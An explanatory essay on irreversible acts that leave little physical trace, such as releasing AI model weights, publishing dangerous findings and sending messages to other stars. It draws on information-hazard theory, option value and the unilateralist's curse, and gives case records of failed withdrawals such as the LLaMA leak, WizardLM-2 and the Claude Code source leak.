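# Irreversible acts that leave almost no physical trace: releasing model weights, publishing dangerous findings and sending messages into space

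## The acts in question and the two claims about them

An informational act is one whose lasting effect is that others now hold, or will one day receive, certain information. Examples include publishing the design of a weapon, posting the file that contains a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model, and beaming a radio message at another star. Such acts seem impossible to undo, and they leave very little for an outsider to see.

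Nuclear technology is a useful comparison because building its facilities leaves visible traces. The three power reactors that joined the grid in 2025 took 62 to 163 months to build, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). An enrichment plant, which concentrates the fissile part of uranium for fuel or bombs, goes up faster, but analysts can still watch it from orbit. Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) follows the construction of one such building at North Korea's main nuclear complex. In mid-December 2024 workers dug large square holes for concrete footings. By April 2025 they had put up a two-storey steel frame, and a year later the site had cooling units, fuel tanks and a line of pylons. Analysts could not tell from the images alone what the building was for. The International Atomic Energy Agency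 (IAEA) has had no inspectors in the country since 2009. It identified the building in August 2026 by comparing satellite pictures with state media photographs of a visit by Kim Jong-un, as AsiaOne's *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reported.

On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI posted the weights of its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that day that the download was 1.56 terabytes and that seven providers were already selling access to K3 through one online marketplace. Uploading that much data over an ordinary office line of one gigabit per second takes about three and a half hours. Making the finished upload public takes minutes at most and requires no construction.

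### Holders, recall and footprints

A holder is any person, organisation or machine that has a usable copy of the information. Recall means getting every holder to lose it, so that the earlier state returns. A publisher who takes down a web page has not recalled it if even one reader saved a copy. A reader who remembers the page is harder still to deal with. Arrow's information paradox, from economics, is a version of this difficulty. A buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but a buyer who has inspected it already has it. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a work of game theory, illustrates the paradox with a would-be defector who has a secret to sell, and removes it with a hypothetical pill that makes the buyer forget.

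Neutralisation is a more modest aim than recall. It means making released information harmless without getting it back. If someone posts a photograph of a house key, the owner cannot retrieve every saved copy but can change the lock. Software makers do much the same when they repair a flaw that a researcher has described in public. An act can therefore be impossible to recall and still do little damage.

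The physical footprint of an act is the materials, energy, equipment, sites and emissions that it requires or leaves behind. Footprint-based monitoring tries to detect an act by observing that footprint, as nuclear inspectors and satellites do. The footprint of an act can be much smaller than that of the preparations for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading AI model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the training runs in large data centres. Publishing the finished model costs almost nothing, and a satellite could watch the data centre for years without showing whether a copy had left it. Similarly, a radio telescope has an enormous dish, but the dish is already there for astronomy, and sending a message with it requires no new building.

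### Model weights, hosted and open

A language model turns the user's words into numbers, combines them with stored numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a prediction of the next word. The stored numbers are the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes them as the parameters that fix how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Training is the expensive process of adjusting the weights until the predictions are good. The trained weights are then saved in a file. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Anyone who has the file, software to run it and a large enough computer can run the model.

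K3 is a useful example because users could reach it first as a hosted model and then as downloadable weights. When Moonshot introduced it earlier in July, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reported, customers could send requests to it over the internet while the company kept the weights, which it promised to release by the 27th. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, spot odd behaviour, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or switch the model off. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

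K3 became an open-weight model on 27 July, meaning that anyone may download its weights. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that developers can now modify it, train it further on their own data and run it on their own machines. ("Open source" is used more loosely, though strictly it requires the training code and data as well.) Under Moonshot's licence, according to Willison, a business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement once its group's revenue passes 20 million dollars over twelve months. Such a term has some force against an established, identifiable company, but less against anyone else.

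Someone who downloads a model too big for them to run may not be a holder in any practical sense. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But other people can lower this barrier without asking the developer. In March 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek posted 641 gigabytes of weights with an empty description page. Willison wrote that within hours another developer was running a version compressed to 352 gigabytes on a desktop computer that sold for 9,499 dollars.

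### Information hazards

The standard vocabulary for harm of this kind comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom leaves out lies and honest mistakes, though they do plenty of damage, as well as harmful commands such as a dictator's order to invade. He sorts hazards by the form in which the information spreads, and three of his types come up repeatedly in debates about secrecy.

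A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Recipients can follow the blueprint without having to work out the design themselves. Model weights fit this category because they specify a model so completely that a computer can run it directly.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can lead to harm even without detailed instructions. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, from which a suitably prepared team may be able to work out the rest. A demonstration helps even when the details stay secret. After August 1945, every government knew that a programme to build such a bomb could succeed.

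An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public. An adversary has to search through many ways to do harm, so a person who singles out a potent one saves the adversary work. Attempts to suppress information can also draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it, though Bostrom calls it a rather dull book. A clumsy attempt to recall information may therefore leave more people holding it than before.

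These types differ in how far the information could conceivably be taken back. Nobody can memorise 2.8 trillion numbers, so weights exist only in files, and one could at least imagine destroying every file. People can remember an idea that fits into a sentence even after every written copy is gone. The typology provides terms for these harms, but Bostrom expressly declines to estimate how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge.

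### Three families of act

Releasing model weights is the newest of the three kinds of act. People worry that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. In favour of release, Bengio and colleagues note that it lets people with little money study and adapt expensive models, for example to minority languages, and lets users keep sensitive data on their own devices. They discuss judging a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. But they caution that a series of releases, each with an acceptably small marginal risk, can together increase risk greatly.

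Dangerous findings are a much older problem. The finding may be a flaw in widely used software or a laboratory result that would help someone spread disease. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) discusses what the security writer Bruce Schneier calls technique propagation. A telephone company suffers little damage if a few specialists know how to cheat a coin-operated telephone, but it has a serious problem if one of them writes a program that lets anybody with a mobile phone call for free, even if the trick is no cleverer. Researchers who see such a danger can keep the finding to themselves or choose managed access, giving it only to vetted people under set conditions. In either case, someone else may reach the same result independently, which is known as rediscovery.

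The third family is messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, or METI, the deliberate sending of signals to other stars. The name also covers the earliest attempt, which *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) dates to 1962, although that signal went only as far as Venus. The best-known message was sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico in 1974 to a star cluster 25,000 light years away. National Geographic recounts that scientists later complained that the senders had not consulted widely. Critics fear that a signal will reveal our existence to a hostile listener. Supporters reply that other civilisations may be keeping quiet until somebody contacts them first. METI fits the pattern of the other two families imperfectly because the message may never reach anyone. Anyone who does receive it will be many years away and out of reach of any request to forget it.

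### Four ways for information to get out

Information can leave its keeper by deliberate release, by accident, through an insider or by theft. In a deliberate release, the party that controls the information decides to publish it. Moonshot announced its release date in advance. In an accident, information gets out without anyone deciding to release it, as when an employee sets a folder to "public" or attaches the wrong document. The accidental counterpart to METI is the stray radio emissions that leak from Earth without being aimed at a star. In an insider leak, someone with legitimate access passes the information on against the keeper's wishes. Theft involves an outsider breaking in to take it.

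How a model or a finding gets out affects who learns of it. A deliberate release is public, because it is meant for people to download the file or read the paper. A thief has good reason to stay quiet and may remain the only new holder for years. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights. This is limited reassurance, since a theft that nobody noticed would leave the same public record. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

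### The two claims, and what hangs on them

The recall claim is that nobody can recall an informational act once it is done. One well-documented case in which every holder lost the information would count against it. Neutralising the act's effects would not refute the claim but would make it matter less.

The monitoring claim is that monitoring for materials, energy and facilities cannot detect such an act in advance. Refuting it would require cases in which outside observers detected preparations for a leak or a transmission from their physical footprint, early enough to intervene. A few real detections among thousands of false alarms would not be enough, so it matters how common real preparations are among everything examined (the base rate).

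Either claim can be true without the other, but the hard cases are acts for which both are true. Demolishing a cathedral is irreversible, but everyone can see it happening. A burglar may steal a painting without leaving a trace, but the police can still find the painting and return it.

These decisions are hard because a society that has not made up its mind may want to wait, but waiting keeps the choice open only for as long as everyone waits. With model weights, as Tse and colleagues observe, a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Waiting means forgoing some research and its benefits, and rediscovery may make the wait pointless. Still, only waiting leaves both options available.

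Nuclear restraint leaves governments some time to respond to new construction. North Korea began another extension at Yongbyon in mid-September 2026 and finished the exterior by late October, and the IAEA was describing it publicly in November, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). Detection did not stop the work, but other governments learned of it while the site was still under construction and had time to protest, bargain or prepare.

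An informational act may offer no such interval, and it needs only one party. Suppose twenty organisations hold copies of something they have agreed to keep secret, and each has a 1% chance per year of letting it out by any route. One leak ends the secrecy, so the chance that it lasts a year is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82%. Over ten years it is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. These figures are invented and real risks would not be independent, but each extra holder and each extra year still makes a leak more likely.

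It therefore matters who may take such a step on everyone's behalf. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) argues that individuals, or even single nations, should not decide alone how to respond to a detected alien signal. The scientists' own declaration of principles, as updated in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), asks them not to reply until international consultations have taken place. A footnote excludes messages sent before any detection, so the declaration does not cover METI as practised so far.

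If both claims hold, enforcement has to happen before the act. Inspecting physical sites would help little, so the effort would have to go into limiting who holds copies, guarding those copies, and testing a model or reviewing a paper while its holder can still decide not to release it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reaches this conclusion for open-weight models, arguing that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible.

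## Theory: why copies and signals cannot be called back

Controls before release matter so much only because nobody seems able to reverse a release afterwards. Someone who copies a file or document for another person keeps the original, so the number of holders goes up by one. The new holder can then make further copies without asking the first. A recall therefore has to reach every copy, including forgotten backups.

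Even if every holder deleted their copies, nobody could prove it. A holder can prove they have a file by producing it, but they have no equivalent way to prove they don't have it. An inspector could fill a whole disk with random data and read it back to confirm that nothing else is left, but that clears only one disk, and there may be another copy elsewhere, such as on a memory stick. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because a kilogram of uranium can only be in one place at a time. They can compare what a plant should have produced with what it has in stock.

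The publisher of an open-weight model usually does not know whom to ask to delete their copies. Tse and colleagues note that anyone who strips out the safeguards can also pass the altered version on to many others. A deletion request would therefore have to cover files that may no longer match the original.

### The odds of a complete recall

The chance of recalling every copy falls quickly as the number of holders grows. In a simple model, n people hold a copy and each deletes it when asked with probability q, independently of the others. Full recall requires all n deletions, so its probability is qⁿ. Even if q is 0.99, which is generous, the chance of full recall is about 37% with 100 holders and about 0.004%, or roughly 1 in 23,000, with 1,000 holders. For an even chance with 1,000 holders, each would have to comply with probability 99.93%.

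On average, only ten of those 1,000 people would keep their copies, which would be a very good result for most campaigns. But if each of the ten passes the file to one more person a month, and the new holders do the same, more than 1,000 people will have it again after seven months. If the ten don't share it, the failed recall may still have done a lot of good.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because holders often respond to the same pressure, and dropping it can greatly change the answer. Suppose there is an even chance that a court backs the request, and that each holder complies with probability 99.99% if it does and 98.01% if it doesn't. Average compliance is still 99%, but the chance of full recall from 1,000 holders rises from 0.004% to about 45%. In the extreme case, one company has all the copies on its server and deletes either all of them or none, so the chance of full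 recall is 99% however many copies there are. Recall is therefore a realistic hope where one authority can reach every holder, for instance when a document has gone only to a firm's own staff.

Differences between holders, by contrast, lower the chance of full recall. If 99 out of 100 holders are certain to delete and the last is certain to refuse, average compliance is again 99%, but the chance of full recall is zero. A request to delete can also lead people to keep something they would otherwise have thrown away. In practice, q can be estimated only from actual withdrawals, but its exact value hardly matters for a public release. Among thousands of anonymous downloaders, at least one will almost certainly refuse, which prevents full recall.

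Neutralisation is less demanding because it can help even when it is incomplete. If 99% of users patch a software flaw, they are safe from it even if the rest never do. Partial neutralisation helps much less with a dangerous open-weight model because, as Tse and colleagues point out, updates work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. Someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to install an update.

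### Signals already on their way

A radio message cannot be recalled even if everyone is willing to comply, because it travels at the speed of light, almost 300,000 kilometres per second, and nothing travels faster. If the sender has second thoughts after a day, the start of the message is already about 26 billion kilometres away, roughly as far as the Voyager 1 probe has got from Earth since its launch in 1977. A correction sent then travels at the same speed, so it never catches up. A listener ten light years away receives the message after ten years and the correction a day later, and the gap is the same for a listener 25,000 light years away. Nobody can send an obstacle to block the message either, because the obstacle would have to overtake it.

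So the message cannot be stopped, even though it may have no holder for years. The signal that left Arecibo in 1974 has been travelling for 52 years and has nearly 25,000 to go. The sender of a long message can break off the transmission, but this holds back only the part not yet sent. A correction might neutralise the message if the listener understood and believed it. But if the sender regrets revealing the Earth's location, a correction reveals it again. Whether anybody could pick up either signal depends on its strength and how far it has to travel.

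### What it is worth to keep the choice open

A developer who holds a model back can still publish it later. The classic economics paper on the value of keeping such a choice open is Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which is about wilderness. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model. In each of two periods, someone decides whether to develop a tract of land or preserve it. Land developed in the first period must stay developed in the second, but preserved land can still be developed. By the start of the second period, the decision-maker has learned what each choice is worth.

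The same reasoning applies to a developer who can publish a model's weights now or test the model for a year first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping the model closed is worth 0 and having it open is worth 2 units in the first year. After that, having it open is worth another 10 if the model proves harmless, which has a probability of 80%, and −30 if it proves to help people do great harm.

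| Choice | First year | Later, if harmless (80%) | Later, if dangerous (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2 | 10 | −30 | 4 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0 | 10 | −30 | 2 |

Releasing now is better than never releasing, by 4 to 0. Waiting is better than either, because a developer who learns that the model is dangerous can leave it closed. The difference of 6 units between the two waiting rows is the value of learning while the choice is still open, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. If R is the later value of release, quasi-option value equals E[max(R, 0)] − max(E[R], 0), which is the expected value of choosing after learning the facts minus the value of the best choice made beforehand. Fisher shows that it can never be negative. The result does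 not depend on risk aversion, so someone who cares only about averages should still give up something to keep the choice open.

The bottom row of the table shows that waiting is worth less than releasing now if the developer learns nothing in the meantime. Tests can justify the year's delay even if they are imperfect. If they never raise a false alarm, they only need to catch a dangerous model more than one time in three. But releasing now is better if there is more than a two-thirds chance that a competitor will release an equivalent model at the end of the year, before the test results are in.

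Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption is only partly true for model weights. Tse and colleagues say that some research on how models work inside requires direct access to the weights, so outsiders may learn less about a model that stays closed. Managed access avoids part of this problem, but it means that a few more parties hold the weights.

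It is unclear how much quasi-option value matters in real decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes two very different results. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that it justified conserving somewhat more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. Their answers implied that, to commit immediately instead of learning more for a year, they would want compensation equal to over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. Neither result applies to releasing model weights.

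A good reply to the whole argument is that waiting can also do irreversible damage. In the OECD chapter's example, a government that postpones action on climate change avoids sinking money into measures it may regret, but the warming continues and some of it cannot be undone. Likewise, a laboratory that withholds a finding about a new disease may protect some people from misuse of the finding while others die for lack of a treatment. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects to strong versions of that principle because every available step, including inaction, creates some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids all of them. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* defends a narrower rule, under which regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay for the option of preventing it later, but it concedes that there are sometimes irreversible harms on all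 sides.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, depending on how far the effects would fade by themselves or could be undone deliberately. This is useful for informational acts, because copies can last indefinitely while their effects fade. The effects of publishing a software flaw, for example, shrink once most people have fixed it. Delay also reduces benefits, because an open model that would have been valuable this year may be obsolete the next. Irreversibility is a reason to wait, but a large enough benefit from acting now can outweigh it. In the invented example, raising the first-year benefit from 2 to anything above 6 makes immediate release the best choice.

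### The unilateralist's curse

The example assumed that one developer makes the decision, with a competitor as a complication. When many parties can each take the same irreversible step, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem and modelled it mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that 100 well-meaning actors could each release something that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 1% chance of misjudging the matter and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

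This calculation is the reverse of the one for recall. Release needs only one of 100 actors to go ahead, while recall needs all 100 to comply, which is why the 63% here and the 37% for recall add up to 100%. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two situations as formally equivalent, and illustrate the need for everyone to comply with an example from Norse myth. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess did not, so he had to stay.

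In their model, each agent estimates the value of the initiative with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, so the initiative is clearly a bad idea. Each agent then has about a 16% chance of judging it good, and with only four agents the chance that at least one acts is about half. None of them is selfish and their errors cancel out on average, but the highest estimate alone determines whether anyone acts. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

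As with recall, shared influences change the result. A hundred laboratories that rely on the same evidence will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their judgements always coincided, the group's risk would fall back to 1%. Having many actors also does no harm when release is in fact a good idea, because only one of them needs to recognise this.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is awkward for information hazards, because telling everyone the secret to discuss whether to release it may already do the harm. The actors also may not know who the others are.

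People who cannot talk to each other can still correct for their own position. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than her estimate, because winning would mean that everyone else valued the item lower. A scientist inclined to publish can similarly ask what the finding is likely to be worth, assuming that everyone else who had it kept quiet. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with four to 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can calculate this reliably.

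The other proposal is that people keep their own beliefs but defer to the group when deciding what to do. The group might follow existing laws and institutions, or hold a vote. Where a vote is impossible, each member can imagine one and act only if a majority would approve. Voting would practically eliminate the danger in the example of the 100 actors, because 51 of them would have to make the same unlikely mistake. A loose precedent is the 1974 agreement among American microbiologists to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines the following February. It is less obvious who should get a vote. A vote among those with the means to carry out an initiative will lean towards going ahead, because people who thought it was a bad idea may never have acquired the means. It will also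 exclude millions of others who may have to live with the consequences.

The usual objection to conformity is that it has a poor historical record. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so an imagined vote among them would have kept him silent. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider electorate. They also accept that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference, but they think scientists are now much less deferential.

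The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against a general principle of conformity. It holds that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone, so such a principle would slow progress further. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, the essay recommends arguing from the specific harm. Several commenters replied that technology now gives single actions more global and less reversible effects than before, which makes the historical record a weaker guide.

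Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks society already manages the problem in many fields. He imagines a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such dangers. For Armstrong, the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. Publication is a much worse case than the malaria drug because nobody can stop an uploaded file from reaching the people who download it, while many people can each stop the drug.

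### Whether knowledge can die out

All of this assumes that released knowledge lasts. Two sociologists of technology, MacKenzie and Spinardi, made the best-known challenge to that assumption in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, equations or diagrams, from tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. People pass on tacit knowledge by working together, so it can vanish if one generation stops practising a skill and does not train the next. If designing nuclear weapons depends on such knowledge, a long enough pause, perhaps two generations, would leave those weapons partly "uninvented". Governments that wanted them back would have to do much of the inventing again.

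*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the study with its evidence, which includes the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Leading physicists there thought the design work would be easy once they had the nuclear material. An early plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, and many of them worked on practical problems that nobody had foreseen.

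MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them said that even their best computer programs were only approximations, and that they relied on judgement built up over years of work and testing. A newcomer with a suitable physics degree needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up. One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

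The spread of the bomb to other countries comes close to a test of how useful a document is by itself. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed without any model. Britain had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, and several of them helped write a manual from memory after the war. The British still needed five years and ended up with a different design.

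This evidence has weaknesses, most of which MacKenzie acknowledges. The designers were fighting a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress how much they depended on experience, although colleagues who favoured a ban did not contradict them. The Soviet and British programmes had to produce their nuclear material as well as design a weapon, so we cannot tell from their length how long the design alone would have taken. Every well-documented foreign programme seems to have succeeded at its first test, which would be surprising if a country without the tacit knowledge were starting from scratch.

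The two authors give three further reasons not to expect too much from uninvention. People who know that a bomb is possible will look more confidently for a way to build one. They can learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. A cruder design might also need less skill, though nobody is known to have tried one. Other writers still take the idea of uninvention seriously. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes an analyst named Ford, who thinks a country that has long been without nuclear weapons may find it "terribly hard to re-learn" how to design them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions.

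None of this amounts to recall. Skills fade because people stop using them, which takes decades and requires everyone to stop, and the knowledge that a bomb is possible survives. MacKenzie and Spinardi agree that explicit knowledge, once widely stored, cannot be lost short of a social catastrophe, and they write that much of what is relevant to nuclear weapons is already irrevocably public.

Their argument does reduce the harm we should expect from publishing a method that takes skill. A paper describing a dangerous laboratory procedure gives readers the steps, but not the skill that comes from carrying them out many times. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. Recreating an arsenal after a long gap would take enough effort that good intelligence agencies might notice before it was finished. After such a method is published, there may therefore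 be time to respond and something physical to look for.

A file that is ready to run offers no such delay. Somebody who downloads a working program for attacking computers does not need to understand how it works. Model weights contain abilities that nobody wrote out as instructions and that a developer could mostly not explain. In a person, such know-how would be tacit and would be lost when the person died, but anyone can copy a file of weights perfectly. MacKenzie noted that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge shifts as machines take over parts of a skill, and with weights it has shifted a long way.

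Some tacit knowledge is still necessary, since training a large model takes experienced engineers and running one of the biggest takes some expertise. But running one open model takes much the same skills as running another, and thousands of people use those skills every day. If everyone who knew how to train such models retired, the existing files would still work for as long as somebody kept a copy and a computer that could run it.

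## Case records: releases that someone tried to withdraw

Several companies have tried to withdraw AI models or software after outsiders had copied them. Three well-documented attempts failed, and a fourth case, in which a withdrawal worked, helps explain why the others failed.

### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Meta offered the weights to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. This managed access lasted a week, until a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so the file needs no central server and Meta had no single company to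 ask for its removal.

Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, is in GitHub's public archive of copyright complaints. In it, a contractor acting for Meta asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository, or project folder, that helped people download the weights. Other users had copied the repository. The contractor had looked at a sample of these copies, known as forks, and stated that all or most of the forks infringed Meta's rights to the same extent as the original. GitHub then acted against the whole network of 403 repositories.

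By that time the torrent had been public for about 17 days, and people were running the models on their own hardware. Willison had the 13-billion-parameter version working on a laptop. A software engineer turned the same version into a chatbot, which users prompted to produce hate speech. He said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. Stanford University researchers who had trained their own variant, Alpaca, held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* concluded that Meta's terms would restrain conscientious researchers but not bad actors.

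In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the full model was available to anyone in the world without monitoring. Senator Josh Hawley's office published the letter as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to track copies, and whether it had sent takedown notices. They put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have known that such a loosely guarded release would spread.

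Meta may not have tried hard to retrieve the first LLaMA model, which limits what we can conclude from the case. Its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success, and in July 2023 Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. A more determined owner might have retrieved more of the copies, but would still have had to deal with the torrent.

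### Microsoft's WizardLM-2, 2024

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 much faster. On 15 April 2024 a team of its researchers in China posted the weights of two language models on Hugging Face, the larger with 141 billion parameters, and Microsoft removed them a few hours later. The team, which called itself WizardLM, apologised to puzzled users for missing toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or harmful text. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again. According to a news report quoted on Slashdot, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board has to approve every model before publication.

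Several people had already downloaded the files and reposted them on GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove the model from the internet, and so far that has proved right. A copy posted by the user alpindale, *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still online in July 2026 and showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The commercial host Featherless was still offering to run the model for customers in May 2026 (*WizardLM-2-8x22B*, 2024). The team's own account, WizardLM, listed no public models in June 2026.

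Microsoft had also weakened its legal position. WizardLM's launch post, *Introducing WizardLM-2*, put both models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and share a work and is irrevocable by its terms. Anyone who re-uploaded the weights could point to that permission. Microsoft might have argued that the team had no authority to grant it, but that complaint would have been harder to make than Meta's.

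Copying also had a benefit, because it let outsiders run a version of the test that Microsoft's team had missed. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had a testing firm called Vijil run toxicity tests on the copied model. The launch post had promised a third model, with 70 billion parameters, within days. The team took down the others before posting it, so nobody outside Microsoft had a file to re-upload.

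Microsoft has since had similar trouble with at least two other models. It published VibeVoice, a speech generator, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it removed the code after finding that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose, according to the project's GitHub log (Microsoft, 2025). Outsiders had already set up a backup. In July 2026, Microsoft released a small image generator under another permissive licence, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). The model later disappeared from Hugging Face, and a user who had archived it posted an unmodified copy. The copy's page, *Mage-Flow*, states that the aim is to keep the files available for research. Some holders, then, keep files simply because they like to archive things, and a request to delete may make them glad they did.

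### Anthropic's Claude Code, 2026

On 31 March 2026, the American company Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update to Claude Code, its tool for writing and editing software with its Claude models. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that contained the tool's full source code, as Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported. The archive held nearly 2,000 files and about 512,000 lines. It held no model weights, so nobody could use it to run Claude independently, but it showed competitors how the tool worked and which unreleased features Anthropic had built. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly spotted the file, and copies of the code were spreading on GitHub within hours.

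Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging. It withdrew the faulty update and complained to GitHub about one repository of leaked code, claiming that most of the repository's forks infringed to the same extent. GitHub disabled the entire network of more than 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Some reports, including heise's *Claude Code Leak*, wrongly give 8,100 as the number of takedown requests.

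The takedowns affected many people who had done nothing wrong. Some developers received notices for forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, including one who had only edited a file of instructions in his fork. The Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said this was unintentional and that the company was working with GitHub to fix it. Within hours, Anthropic had narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks (Jenkins 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*), about 1% of what GitHub had disabled.

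The notices helped Anthropic somewhat by making exact copies harder to find, but it is less clear how many survived. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a personal blog post on wshoffner.dev, reports that people archived the code on decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices. It also reports over 41,500 forks, about five times as many as GitHub disabled. This is weak evidence, although it would be surprising if every copy had disappeared after so many people had downloaded the code.

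Meanwhile the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used a competing AI tool, OpenAI's Codex, to rewrite the core of the program overnight in a different programming language. The result, Claw-Code, collected some 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still there a month later. Copyright protects the way a program is written, but generally not its ideas and methods. Jenkins thinks that Claw-Code may still count as a derivative work, which would need Anthropic's permission, but no court has ruled on this. It is also unclear how much of the original Anthropic owns, because Claude Code itself reportedly wrote about 90% of the code, and American courts have refused copyright to works that an AI produces without a human author.

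A rewrite of this kind used to take a team months. If an AI tool can do it in a night, an owner has very little time to remove the original before someone turns it into a version that takedown notices may not cover.

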